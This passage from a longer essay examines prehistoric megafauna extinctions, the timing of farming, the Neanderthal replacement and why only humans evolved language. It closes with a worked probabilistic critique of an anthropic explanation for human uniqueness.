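Large animals began to disappear during the same period. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 recent species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Few small mammals died out on the continents, and no extinctions in the previous 66 million years had been so biased towards large species.

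Large animals died out at very different times in different places. Australia lost all its land mammals over 50 kilograms, mostly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas, the extinctions began about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its giant birds about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. Africa and southern Asia, where hominins had lived longest, lost the fewest species.

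Svenning and colleagues attribute the extinctions to people, mainly because the extinctions followed human arrival around the world. Earlier ice ages were about as severe as the last one but didn't cause similar losses. Also, most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical regions, and many could live in varied habitats and eat varied food.

DNA from the surviving species also supports this. An animal inherits two copies of most of its DNA, and in a small population the two copies tend to have a more recent common ancestor. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues used this in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) to estimate the past populations of 139 large species. In their overall model, populations shrank by about 3 per cent between a million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89 per cent after that. To test whether climate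 could explain the decline, they fitted a climate model to the populations before 100,000 years ago and used it to predict later ones. Its predictions were good at first but became steadily worse after 75,000 years ago, and models based on human arrival did better.

This is good evidence against climate as the main cause, but less direct evidence for hunting. The human models use the dates when people arrived, so they would also fit any other lasting cause that began at about the same time. Genetic methods also estimate breeding populations, which can differ greatly from the number of animals alive, and they have trouble separating events that happened close together in time.

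Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reached the opposite conclusion for North America. They roughly estimated the numbers of people and large animals from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, animal numbers fell when the climate cooled but showed no relation to human numbers. Critics replied that nobody can estimate either population accurately for that period, but Stewart and colleagues disputed this. Broughton and Weitzel's *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (2018), an earlier analysis of the same dates, had linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate.

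Hunters can also wipe out a species without becoming more numerous. If a herd of 10,000 animals can grow by at most 4 per cent a year and hunters kill 5 per cent, the herd shrinks by about 1 per cent a year and is gone in roughly 900 years. A steady human population could do this if it kept killing the same share of the herd as the animals became scarcer. The lack of a correlation in North America is therefore weak evidence that people were harmless.

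Humans were probably the main cause of large-animal extinctions worldwide, and cooling may have contributed in some regions. The evidence is less complete in Australia, where archaeologists have found no kill sites. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) re-examines a cut in the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo that earlier researchers had attributed to butchery, and concludes that people probably made it after the bone had dried out or fossilised.

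Neanderthals had already hunted large animals, however, including rhinoceroses and elephants. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* uses a simulation to estimate how far hunters reduced the amount of vegetation that large animals ate. The estimated reduction was 0 to 39 per cent in the warm period before the last ice age, when Neanderthals lived in Europe, and 0 to 82 per cent soon after the ice age, when only modern humans did. These ranges overlap, so Neanderthals may have had a similar effect. Svenning and colleagues attribute the greater destruction by modern humans to their larger populations and changing culture. Language could have contributed to both, but we cannot separate its effect from that of better weapons using the extinctions alone.

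### Why farming came when it did

People took up farming independently in at least eleven regions, according to *Let's go fishing*. The earliest cereals with physical changes from domestication date from 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, although people were cultivating wild plants before then. Farming began later in some of the other regions. The peoples of these regions had long been separated, and all had inherited the capacity for language long before they took up farming, so that capacity cannot explain why they did so within the same few thousand years.

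Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, proposed that the climate prevented farming during the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. Before the warm Holocene began, much of the world was dry, and the air held little carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. *Uncooling the planet* (2025) puts the lowest level at 180 to 200 parts per million, compared with about 270 later, and notes that the wild relatives of many crops grow poorly at that concentration.

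The climate was also unstable. Sea temperatures off California swung by about 8°C over centuries and millennia during the ice age, but by only about 2°C in the Holocene. People need many generations to develop reliable crops, and a sudden cold spell could have ruined that work before it was finished. Richerson and colleagues argue that once the climate settled, competition made farming compulsory in the long run. Communities that got more food from their land grew, and their neighbours had to copy them or be displaced.

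If this is right, Zhu's interval between modern behaviour and farming is a poor measure of how quickly language takes effect, because the climate may have prevented farming for much of that time.

But there is no sign that anyone farmed during an earlier warm period, between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the climate was at least as warm as today and carbon dioxide was about as high as in the early Holocene. That period lasted longer than farming has existed, and modern humans with the capacity for language were probably alive throughout it. A favourable climate was therefore not enough. People may have been too few, or known too little about plants, or had other reasons to keep foraging. People in most of western North America also remained hunter-gatherers until Europeans arrived, though much of the land there seems suitable for crops. Climate explains why farming did not start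 during the ice age better than it explains why farming started at all.

### Numbers and weight

Estimates of the world's population just before farming began range from about one million to ten million. Researchers extrapolate these figures from the population density of recent hunter-gatherers. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* gives about 600 million for 1700 and more than 8 billion for 2023. If there were 5 million people 12,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of only 0.04 per cent a year until 1700. It has since grown by about 0.8 per cent a year, roughly 20 times as fast.

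Farming did not immediately cause a population boom. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that early farmers in the Near East's Fertile Crescent multiplied at about the same rate as hunter-gatherers in western North America. Farming's advantage is hard to detect until thousands of years later.

Biomass followed a similar course. The totals in this table come from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The share for 10,000 years ago assumes at most 10 million people with an average weight of 50 kilograms.

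| Date | Weight of land mammals | Share made up of humans and their animals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 million tonnes | Almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 million tonnes | Less than 1% |
| 1850 | 250 million tonnes | About 80% |
| Today | About 1,100 million tonnes | About 98% |

The early totals are very uncertain. They are based on a 2008 calculation by Anthony Barnosky, and according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, people who quote it usually ignore how rough it is. The share in 1850 also depends on whether whales are counted. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), Lior Greenspoon's team estimates that all wild mammals, on land and at sea, weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, as much as humans and their domestic mammals together.

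Even the present figures are disputed. Our World in Data uses an estimate of about 20 million tonnes for all wild land mammals, but a rival method gives 55 million for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, reject the higher figure as unreasonable. If it were correct, those species would still make up only about 5 per cent of the weight of land mammals. Either way, humans became dominant by weight only in the past few thousand years. Before that, hunter-gatherers had helped to eliminate most of the largest animals while making up less than 1 per cent of the weight of land mammals.

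By other measures, humans are not dominant. Plants make up roughly 80 per cent of the weight of living things and bacteria most of the rest, while humans make up about 0.01 per cent. Ants outnumber people by more than a million to one. Microbes have also changed the planet more than people have, by adding oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago.

But these comparisons are between one species and very large groups, such as the more than 15,000 species of ant. A better counterexample is a single fungus that has helped wipe out about 90 species of amphibian, although international trade probably helped it spread. The safer claim is therefore only that humans dominate other large animals.

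### How long is the interval?

Miyagawa and colleagues put the first split among living populations at about 135,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, some 123,000 years or 4,900 generations of 25 years after the split. That gap is less than 0.2 per cent of the 66 million years since most dinosaurs died out, but almost 25 times as long as recorded history. Given the margin of error on the date of the split, the gap could be anywhere from 103,000 to 143,000 years, and the capacity for language may be much older than the split.

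The next table repeats the calculation for other proposed dates. The last column shows how fast people's knowledge would have had to grow, on average, to become 100 times as large by the time farming began. The hundredfold increase is arbitrary, chosen to make the dates easier to compare.

| Language appears | Years to the lasting migration | Years to farming | Generations to farming | Growth needed per generation |
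|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years ago | 0 | 38,000 | 1,520 | 0.30% |
| 135,000 years ago | 85,000 | 123,000 | 4,920 | 0.09% |
| 500,000 years ago | 450,000 | 488,000 | 19,520 | 0.02% |
| 1.9 million years ago | 1.85 million | 1.89 million | 75,520 | 0.006% |

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If language appeared 50,000 years ago, farming followed within about 4 per cent of that lifespan, which is rapid by evolutionary standards. If language appeared 135,000 years ago, the gap is 12 per cent, which is still fairly rapid. If it appeared 500,000 years ago, the gap is almost half the lifespan of a species, and several hominin species died out before farming began. If *Homo erectus* had language 1.9 million years ago, the gap is nearly twice the lifespan of a typical species, which is not rapid.

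The definition of dominance matters most if language appeared late. If language appeared 50,000 years ago, humans began to spread worldwide at once but took more than 40,000 years to make up most of the weight of land mammals. If it appeared 500,000 years ago, dominance came long afterward by either measure.

Even over the shortest interval, the change need not have been sudden enough for people to notice. If knowledge grew by 0.3 per cent a generation, a band with 1,000 useful pieces of knowledge would gain three in 25 years.

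### The Neanderthals as a test

The replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans is the closest thing to a test of whether language determined which species prevailed. Both species had large brains and hunted many of the same animals. In 2014 Tom Higham and colleagues dated material from 40 European sites and concluded that Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

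That is only about 100 to 220 generations, but a small advantage would have been enough. Suppose modern humans went from a tenth of the combined population to 99 per cent. Their numbers would have had to grow only about 3 to 7 per cent faster per generation than those of Neanderthals. If Neanderthal couples raised 2 children to adulthood on average, modern human couples would have needed to raise between 2.06 and 2.14.

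Language could have given modern humans this advantage. People with a richer language might have shared food across wider networks, or learned sooner where the herds had gone. If Neanderthals also spoke, language could explain why modern humans prevailed only if modern humans had the better language. Warmer clothing, safer hunting or a shorter interval between births could also have given them an advantage of a few per cent.

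Another possible explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is their small population. Only a few thousand were probably breeding, scattered from Spain to Siberia. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of various sizes without any competition from modern humans. In the simulations, inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random swings in births and deaths could together wipe out even a population of 5,000 within 10,000 years. But the result depends on how much trouble Neanderthals had finding mates, which nobody knows, and they had already survived for several hundred thousand years.

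Modern humans also had a reserve population in Africa. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman modelled bands of modern humans and Neanderthals that were equally capable and replaced one another at random. Modern humans eventually took over because new bands kept arriving from Africa and few or none went the other way. They could fail many times and try again until the Neanderthals were gone. The model fits the history of failed migrations well. It doesn't show that the two species were equally capable, but it does show that replacement alone doesn't prove superior ability.

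The climate probably contributed, since Europe went through several severe cold spells at about this time. Neanderthals had survived earlier ones, so cold alone is unlikely to have been enough. But it could have emptied regions that modern humans then settled first.

Interbreeding also accounts for part of the Neanderthals' disappearance. Living people outside Africa have about 1 to 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. If the two populations had simply merged, a share of 2 per cent would mean there were 49 modern humans for every Neanderthal. The real imbalance was probably smaller, because natural selection later removed some Neanderthal DNA. Absorption explains how Neanderthals could vanish without anyone killing them, but not why modern humans were so much more numerous.

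An earlier episode is a problem for any explanation based on language alone. Modern humans lived in what is now Israel between about 120,000 and 90,000 years ago. They buried their dead and collected seashells, some with holes that may have held a string. By 60,000 years ago, Neanderthals were living there. Whether the Neanderthals drove the modern humans out or moved into empty land, people who probably had the capacity for language did not keep the territory.

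*The shaping of human diversity* suggests, as a working hypothesis, that the last archaic humans in Africa disappeared at about the same time as those in Eurasia. If so, *Homo sapiens* shared Africa with other hominins for well over 100,000 years. Either the decisive part of language came late, or language gave its speakers a lasting advantage only once their numbers, knowledge and circumstances allowed them to use it.

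## Why has no second species evolved language?

Humans are the only living species with language. Sharing some of early humans' circumstances doesn't seem to be enough to produce it. Three-Toed Sloth's blog post *Word* (2005) points out that lions are highly social and get their food in groups on the African savannah, yet can't talk.

Most theories of how language began do not address why no second species has evolved it. Szabolcs Számadó and Eörs Szathmáry compared 11 of them, including theories that propose gossip, hunting, courtship or toolmaking as the first use of language. They asked whether each could explain why early speakers were honest, how words came to refer to real things, why language is so general, and why only humans have it. According to *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, only the hunting and toolmaking theories could explain the first three, and none could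 explain why only humans have language.

### Does language pay?

Dessalles (2020), in *Language*, suggests that researchers have been too quick to assume that language is useful. He collects statements from linguists and biologists who call its advantages "obvious" or "enormous", and asks why other primates were immune to them. His argument has three steps:

1. Natural selection works quickly when each small change helps. A species can change significantly within a few hundred generations.
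2. If small steps towards language had helped apes, they would have taken those steps long ago.
3. Apes are therefore probably at a local optimum, where no small change in how they communicate would leave them better off.

On this view, other apes are not on their way to language, and our ancestors must have got past the fitness valley through some unusual event. The argument's first step overstates how fast selection works. Selection is fast only when useful variation already exists, and a new mutation may take a very long time to arise. But chimpanzees have had some 240,000 generations since their line separated from ours, so lack of time is not a convincing explanation either.

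Dessalles then argues that most theories explain why people would listen but not why they would speak. A speaker who shares useful information helps possible rivals, and someone who stays silent can benefit from what others say without giving anything in return. Yet people speak about 16,000 words a day on average and spend between a fifth and a third of their waking time in conversation. They compete to be heard, often by several people at once, and much of what they say is trivial. One of his recorded examples is about a third-division football team that reached the semi-finals of a national cup. If people were trading valuable information, he argues, they would speak sparingly and compete to listen.

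This is good evidence that the advantage of language is not obvious, but it doesn't show that language is a net loss. Modern conversation may be a poor guide to what the first speakers talked about. Trivial talk takes little effort when people are sitting together anyway, and one useful warning could make up for years of it. The blog post on lions suggests that many weak advantages may have together favored language only in hominins. Dessalles rejects such combinations as less simple than a single main cause, but the simplest explanation need not be correct.

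### Why listen to words that cost nothing?

Even a willing speaker needs listeners who believe what they hear. Zhu mentioned this problem in passing, and an example with invented numbers illustrates it. Two apes share a small fruit tree. On one day in five there is also fruit in a distant valley, and only one ape, the speaker, knows when. If the other ape, the listener, walks to the valley, it gains 6 units when there is fruit and loses 4 when there is none. Whenever the listener leaves, the speaker gains 1 unit by having the near tree to itself.

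| What the apes do | Listener's average daily gain | Speaker's average daily gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker always announces fruit, listener believes it | −2 | 1 |
| Listener ignores the speaker | 0 | 0 |
| Speaker is honest, listener believes it | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Both apes would do better with honest communication than with none. But a speaker who loses nothing by speaking does best to announce fruit every day, whether or not there is any. The listener then does best to ignore the announcements, which leaves the speaker no reason to make them. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* makes the general point that honest communication develops easily between animals with shared interests but is much harder to establish when their interests conflict.

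Kinship can bring interests closer together. In the theory of kin selection, an animal's genes benefit from help to a relative in proportion to how closely the two are related. A speaker who lies about the valley gains 1 unit, and the listener loses 4. If the listener is a full sibling, half of that loss, or 2 units, counts against the speaker's genes, so the lie is a net loss for them. If the listener is a cousin, only an eighth counts, or half a unit, and the lie is a net gain. Honeybees fit this pattern, since workers in a hive are close relatives and trust one another's dances. But naked mole-rats also live in colonies of close relatives and have nothing like language, so trust is not enough. Dessalles adds that members of hunter-gatherer bands are not closely related on average, and that people readily talk to strangers.

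Reputation can also keep speakers honest. The ape that walks to an empty valley knows it has been misled. If it never believes the speaker again, the liar gains 1 unit once but loses 0.2 units a day from then on. The liar therefore loses overall if the two would have spent more than five more days together. Many animals live for years in groups whose members recognise one another, so lying may be a smaller obstacle than it first appears.

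*Functionally Flexible Signaling and the Origin of Language* goes further and rejects deceit as an important barrier. It argues that language is neither honest nor dishonest in itself, since any mature speaker can use it both ways. That is true, but listeners still need messages to be right often enough. In the example, listeners benefit from believing the speaker as long as more than 40 per cent of its announcements are true. Early language could therefore have survived a good deal of lying, though not an unlimited amount.

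People also warn one another about liars. This makes reputation much more powerful, but listeners have to trust the warning, so gossip is better at keeping speakers honest than at getting a language started. Dessalles also asks why anyone would warn others without getting something in return.

### Who benefits from teaching?

Even an honest speaker needs a reason to share what it knows. In the example, the speaker gained by telling the truth, but an animal that reveals a good technique often gains nothing. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma. Individuals who copy a discovery avoid the work of making it, so they all have less reason to discover anything. Discoverers can protect themselves by hiding what they know, but then others can't build on it.

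Laland (2016), in *The origins of language in teaching*, argues that language first evolved for teaching relatives. Parents benefit when their children learn, so they have a reason both to speak and to be truthful. An earlier mathematical model could help explain why other species did not evolve language too. Fogarty, Strimling and Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Teaching*, found that teaching is worthwhile only for a narrow range of skills, because the young can learn easy skills alone or by copying, and few adults have very difficult skills to teach.

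The table below illustrates the argument with a simpler calculation and invented numbers. Each skill benefits a child by 10 units, and half of any benefit to the child goes to the parent's genes. A tendency to teach takes 1 unit from the parent, whether or not the parent knows the skill.

| Skill | Parents who know it | Child's chance of learning untaught | Child's chance of learning if taught | Average benefit to the parent's genes |
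|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 80% | 30% | 80% | 2 |
| Very difficult | 1% | 0% | 50% | 0.025 |
| Very difficult, but common in the group | 60% | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |

Teaching is advantageous for moderately difficult skills and for difficult skills that have become common. According to *The evolution of teaching*, cumulative culture made the second case possible in humans because it left adults with valuable knowledge that their children could not easily acquire alone. That would explain why teaching is rare in other animals and usually limited to one task, such as meerkats teaching their pups to handle scorpions.

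This is the most promising of the proposed solutions because it gives a reason why other apes did not evolve language. It also describes a kind of gradual change that Dessalles considers unlikely, in which slowly changing conditions keep increasing the value of communication. But it reverses the order in Zhu's explanation, since it requires some cumulative culture before language. It also doesn't explain why teachers needed words when they could demonstrate, or why people teach and talk to so many non-relatives. Loverdo and Viciana offer a possible answer to the last question with a model in which teachers and learners form a kind of market. Teachers could then gain from unrelated pupils, as a skilled hunter might if his apprentices gave him meat.

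Dessalles argues instead that speakers benefit because talking advertises their qualities as friends. He thinks the decisive change was the invention of weapons that let anyone kill a sleeping or unsuspecting companion at little risk. Alert friends who could anticipate danger then became more valuable than strong ones. People show that they are alert by talking about anything unexpected, even a football result. Nobody can befriend everyone, because friends have to spend time together, so even mediocre talkers have a reason to compete for friends like themselves.

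Dessalles's idea explains why people talk so much and why only hominins do. It draws on Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they handicap the signaller. *The Handicap Principle* rejects this as a general explanation of honest signals, but Dessalles's model needs only the narrower assumption that alert people find it easier to be interesting. A bigger difficulty is that chimpanzees also kill one another, at a rate Dessalles describes as similar to humans', so an alert friend should be valuable to them too. Also, no one knows whether the first dangerous weapons came before the first words.

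### Rare preconditions

Perhaps many species would benefit from language but few have the traits needed to evolve it. The traits usually proposed include a large brain, a long childhood and precise control of the voice or hands. Each has drawbacks that some benefit other than language must first have outweighed. The human brain, for instance, uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a long childhood requires parents to feed their young for years.

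If a species needs several unusual traits at once, language could be very rare even though none of the traits is. For example, if language required five traits that each occurred independently in one mammal species in ten, only one species in 100,000 would have all five, and there are only about 7,000 living mammal species. In reality the traits are not independent, since large brains and long childhoods tend to occur together, so the combination should be less rare than this.

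Elephants have large brains, childhoods of a decade or more and lasting family groups, and they can imitate sounds. If these traits were enough for language, elephants should have something much closer to it. Someone who thinks language depends on a combination of traits can add another requirement, such as more neurons in the cortex or the exact memory for order that Jon-And and colleagues emphasise. That may be right, but the explanation can't be refuted if its defenders add a requirement for every counterexample. Control of the voice is also a doubtful requirement, since apes could sign instead.

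Dessalles objects that researchers who explain language by a precondition found only in humans must still explain why other species lack it and how it led to language. This objection is fair against explanations based on a single trait, such as a special talent for imitation, but weaker against those based on a combination of ordinary traits, because the rarity of the combination needs no further cause.

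*Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that selection can only modify what a lineage already has, so distant relatives are less likely to evolve the same solution, even under similar pressures. Language should therefore have been most likely to evolve a second time among our closest relatives, the group that has lost the most species.

### Speakers who died out

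In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the gap between humans and apes, like gaps between other living groups, depends on how many related forms have died out. He predicted that it would widen as apes disappeared. He also wrongly ranked some living human peoples as closer to apes than others. But his general point about extinction holds, and people are still widening the gap, since every species of great ape is now endangered.

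About 110,000 years ago, perhaps six kinds of hominin were alive, including Neanderthals, Denisovans and the last *Homo erectus* on Java. If Neanderthals and Denisovans could talk, more than one species had language then, and ours has been the only one for just a few tens of thousands of years.

But extinction of this kind explains only why one species has language today. Neanderthals probably inherited any language they had from the ancestor they shared with us, so they would not have evolved it separately. There is no evidence that any two lineages did.

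The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij investigated how often such lost origins mislead us. His *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006) compared 23 traits that supposedly evolved once, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and language, with 55 known to have evolved repeatedly, including eyes and venom injection. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, most of the supposedly unique traits were more than half a billion years old. This would be odd if the traits were simply hard to evolve, but it makes sense if time has destroyed the evidence of other origins.

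Vermeij also looked at lineages that had fairly recently evolved traits known to have arisen more than once. One such trait is a tooth on the shell that some marine snails use to catch prey. Between 50 and 75 per cent of the lineages with a fossil record had five or fewer species, and such small groups can easily vanish without leaving fossils. Suppose a trait evolves five times and each lineage has a 20 per cent chance of surviving to the present. If any survive, there is a 61 per cent chance that only one does, in which case the trait will look unique.

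Vermeij's argument fits language poorly because language is by far the youngest trait on his list, so evidence of other origins has had little time to decay. Vermeij could reply that even recent language leaves no fossils, so a talking animal without complex tools could vanish without a trace. He believes that language is useful enough to appear again if evolution started over, but his survey supports that claim better for ancient traits than for language.

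### Can the first holder keep others out?

Live Science reports that Vermeij had a second explanation for traits that appear only once. He suggested that the first genetic code gave its holders such an advantage that no later code could spread. Biologists call this incumbency. An established species already uses the available food, space or light efficiently, while a newcomer's first version of the same trait is usually poor, so the newcomer loses the competition before its version can improve.

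In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue that a trait with only one known origin need not have been improbable, because other origins may have been lost to extinction or prevented by the first holder (incumbency). They are responding to the idea that human evolution required hard steps, changes whose expected waiting time is very long.

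*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* uses microbes that live on light as its example of incumbency. Some capture light with chlorophyll and others with a substance called retinal. One method makes better use of the available light and the other needs less protein, so neither could displace the other. The paper argues that together they left no room for a third method, even if one could have evolved easily in an empty world.

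Mills and colleagues distinguish this from "pulling up the ladder", where a successful form of life destroys the conditions that allowed it to arise. For instance, the first microbes arose without oxygen, but their descendants added so much oxygen to the air that life could no longer begin in the same way.

Another example from the paper shows that the first holder of a trait does not always keep others out. The ancestors of plants and many algae acquired their light-gathering bodies by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing independently only 90 to 140 million years ago, when the world was already full of plants and algae. Only three such species are known, so extinction could easily have hidden this origin from us, which supports the argument from extinction.

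Mills and colleagues suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates generally, before our species drove the others to extinction. They do not claim to have disproved the idea of hard steps. Competition among hominins is plausible, and may have contributed to the disappearance of the Neanderthals. But in that case our species would have replaced another that may already have had language, rather than prevented language from evolving.

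Blocking by humans is not a plausible explanation for most other animals, because they had ample time to evolve language before humans could have blocked them. Toothed whales have existed for more than 30 million years, while humans have lived on several continents for about 50,000, less than 0.2 per cent of that time. Parrots are also a very old group, and humans do not compete with whales or parrots for a way of life that would depend on talking. Even chimpanzees and bonobos had at least four million years before the earliest date anyone in this debate proposes for language.

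No other species evolved language even in regions that hominins reached late, so something other than human competition kept it from evolving there. Monkeys lived in South America for more than 30 million years before people arrived, and some of them use stone tools. New Caledonia had toolmaking crows but no people until about 3,000 years ago. These cases don't show that language is extremely improbable, because only a few lineages in such places seem remotely suited to it.

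### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can be partly true together. Conflicting interests and missing preconditions could explain why few lineages ever reached language, while extinction and competition could explain why only one of several speaking hominins is left. They still make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
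| Speaking rarely pays | Animals share information mainly when the sender also gains | Wild animals that freely inform unrelated rivals at a cost to themselves |
| Words are too cheap to trust | Flexible signals appear mainly among relatives or long-term partners | Animals that keep relying on cheap signals from strangers with opposed interests |
| Teaching pays only in rare conditions | Complex skills spread through a group before language develops | Good evidence of full language long before any skills that were hard to learn alone |
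| Preconditions are rare | Every species without language lacks at least one of a fixed list of traits | A species with every trait on the list but no language |
| Other speakers died out | Some extinct hominins had language | Evidence that Neanderthals, Denisovans and earlier hominins all lacked it |
| The first holder blocks others | Language is more likely to evolve where no speaker already lives | Many suitable species that lived for millions of years without a speaking competitor and never developed language |

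Researchers can test the predictions about trust and motive on living animals, and some evidence already suggests that motive matters. Dessalles notes that human children, from about the age of one, point at surprising things just to share them, while apes point mainly to get something. Chimpanzees take account of who is listening when they give alarm calls, so they have some awareness of an audience, but they may have too little to gain from telling one another things.

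## What can the anthropic explanation account for?

The explanations compared so far concern the animals that lack language. An anthropic explanation concerns the people who ask about it. Zhu's version combines three separate arguments:

1. Observers who can ask about language exist only after some species has acquired it.
2. A second species is unlikely to acquire language soon after the first, because so little time has passed.
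3. The first species becomes dominant and prevents a second from acquiring language.

Only the argument about observers relies on a selection effect. The argument about time applies to any rare event. If a place has a serious flood about once a century, another is unlikely in the week after one, whether or not anyone is there to see it. The argument about dominance concerns causes such as hunting and competition for land, which would operate even if nobody ever thought about them.

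### How selection changes the evidence

Suppose species on Earth cross into language at random, at a constant average rate of λ crossings per million years. The chance of no crossing in *t* million years is *e*^(−λ*t*), and the probability density of a first crossing at time *t* is λ*e*^(−λ*t*). The chance that the first crossing falls within a short period is this density multiplied by the period's length.

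Start the clock 66 million years ago, when most dinosaurs died out, and treat the human crossing as having happened about now, so *t* = 66. Suppose also that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, so the last possible date for a crossing is *T* = 1,066. People can ask the question only if a crossing happens before *T*, which has a probability of 1 − *e*^(−λ*T*). To allow for this selection effect, we divide by that probability:

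λ*e*^(−λ*t*) / (1 − *e*^(−λ*T*))

The table compares the two densities for four possible rates.

| Average wait for a crossing | λ | Density ignoring selection | Density allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 0.1 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| 100 million years | 0.01 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| 1 billion years | 0.001 | 0.00094 | 0.0014 |
| 1 trillion years | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00094 |

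An average wait of 100 million years for language to evolve fits the date when humans evolved it about 5,000 times better than an average wait of a trillion years if we ignore observer selection, but only 5.5 times better if we account for it. With an average wait of a trillion years, language would never evolve on most planets, but anyone able to ask about it would live on one of the few where it evolved in time.

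The selection effect makes no difference at the highest rate, an average of one crossing every 10 million years. At that rate, a crossing will almost certainly happen before Earth becomes uninhabitable, so learning that one did happen adds nothing. A wait of 66 million years would still be unlikely, which makes the date fit this rate 38 times worse than a rate of one per 100 million years. The selection effect therefore removes most of the evidence against language being a freak accident, but none of the evidence against language being easy to evolve. This means it doesn't help show that language could be easy to evolve and still be rare, as Zhu had hoped.

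How likely the freak accident is depends on what we believed beforehand, because the date fits all very low rates about equally well. If we start by treating the four rates in the table as equally likely, the trillion-year wait ends up with a probability of about 12 per cent, compared with 0.02 per cent if we ignore selection. But nothing justifies stopping at a trillion years. If we replace that rate with nine lower ones, each a tenth of the one before, and again start by treating all the rates as equally likely, those nine end up with a combined probability of about 56 per cent.

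*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) discusses the same formula as applied to the origin of life, where the same difficulty arises. Life seems to have appeared within about half a billion years of Earth's formation, and a 2002 study took this as strong evidence that life begins easily. Later work found that this result came largely from the study's starting assumptions about the rate at which life begins. When each power of ten for that rate was assumed equally likely, the early date only weakly favoured high rates, and low ones remained plausible.

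The result also depends on when the habitable period ends. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use the history of life to assess how hard human intelligence was to evolve. They call a billion years an upper bound on the time left, since some natural event might have ended the habitable period for large animals much sooner. If only 100 million years remained, the density would be 0.0064 for a rate of one crossing per 100 million years and 0.0060 for a vanishingly low rate. These densities are so close that selection would remove practically all the evidence against an accident.

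### Too soon for a second

The capacity for language is probably at least 135,000 years old. If species cross the language threshold once per 100 million years on average, the chance of a second crossing within 135,000 years is only about 0.14 per cent. The absence of a second crossing therefore doesn't require a dominant species to explain it.

Assuming a higher rate doesn't fix the argument about dominance. A second crossing within 135,000 years would be more likely than not only if the rate were more than five per million years. At that rate, some species would almost certainly have acquired language within a million years of the dinosaurs' extinction, but none did until humans, much later. The long period before humans is much better evidence about the rate than the short period since. So if the rate has been constant, a second crossing was very unlikely even without human dominance.

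But the rate was probably not constant, because a close relative with a large brain, skilled hands and a long childhood was more likely to acquire language than a lemur was. Suppose that five other kinds of hominin lived alongside *Homo sapiens* for 70,000 years, each with a rate of one crossing per two million years. The chance that at least one would acquire language is then about 16 per cent, more than 100 times the earlier figure. At these rates, the lack of a second speaking hominin would be a little less expected, and competition or extinction could have made a real difference.

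A rate that changes over time also weakens the evidence against language being easy. If no lineage could acquire language until 6 million years ago, a rate of one crossing per 10 million years from then on gives the observed date a density of 0.055, while a vanishingly low rate gives it 0.001. The high rate then fits the date about 55 times better, whereas it fitted about 7 times worse when the starting point was 66 million years ago. Whether the date counts for or against easy language depends on when language first became possible.

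A late start would mean that language evolves quickly once a lineage has the right traits. But those traits might be extremely rare, so the difficulty could lie in acquiring them.

### Objections from Zhu's readers

Several commenters on Zhu's essay saw that its conclusion doesn't follow. One pointed out that people today would probably tolerate a second speaking species, which would be far behind them in institutions and technology. They might restrict that species if it became powerful, but becoming powerful could take it millennia, during which observers would see two species with language.

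Another reader replied that the important rivals were other hominins, since eliminating Neanderthals brought much greater rewards than eliminating parrots would have. But this is ordinary competition between species, not a selection effect, and it doesn't explain whales, elephants and parrots.

A third reader made the argument about time. The first critic accepted it, but noted that it takes for granted that language rarely evolves.

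The same critic noted that the selection effect, if anything, makes language look harder to evolve. Another reader went further and said that human language is no evidence that language is easy to evolve, so it could be an accident with odds of one in 10^50. The mere fact that humans have language is indeed no evidence of this, at least if we count only planets with observers. The date when language appeared adds a little evidence, so one crossing per 100 million years is still favoured over a freak accident in the table, but only by a factor of 5.5.

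The most damaging objection is that the anthropic explanation cannot account for why no wild species has even partial language. Most birds have brains too small for them to dominate the planet, but a bird might still manage one per cent of human language. A planet could have dozens of bird and monkey species with 50 learned words and a few rules for combining them, and still have observers like us. Zhu could answer only by claiming that any species with a little language soon acquires full language and becomes dominant. The reader who raised the objection thought this clearly false of small or short-lived animals.

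Other readers mentioned Koko and Kanzi as animals with partial language, but if apes can learn such a system from people, it is harder to explain why wild apes don't have one.

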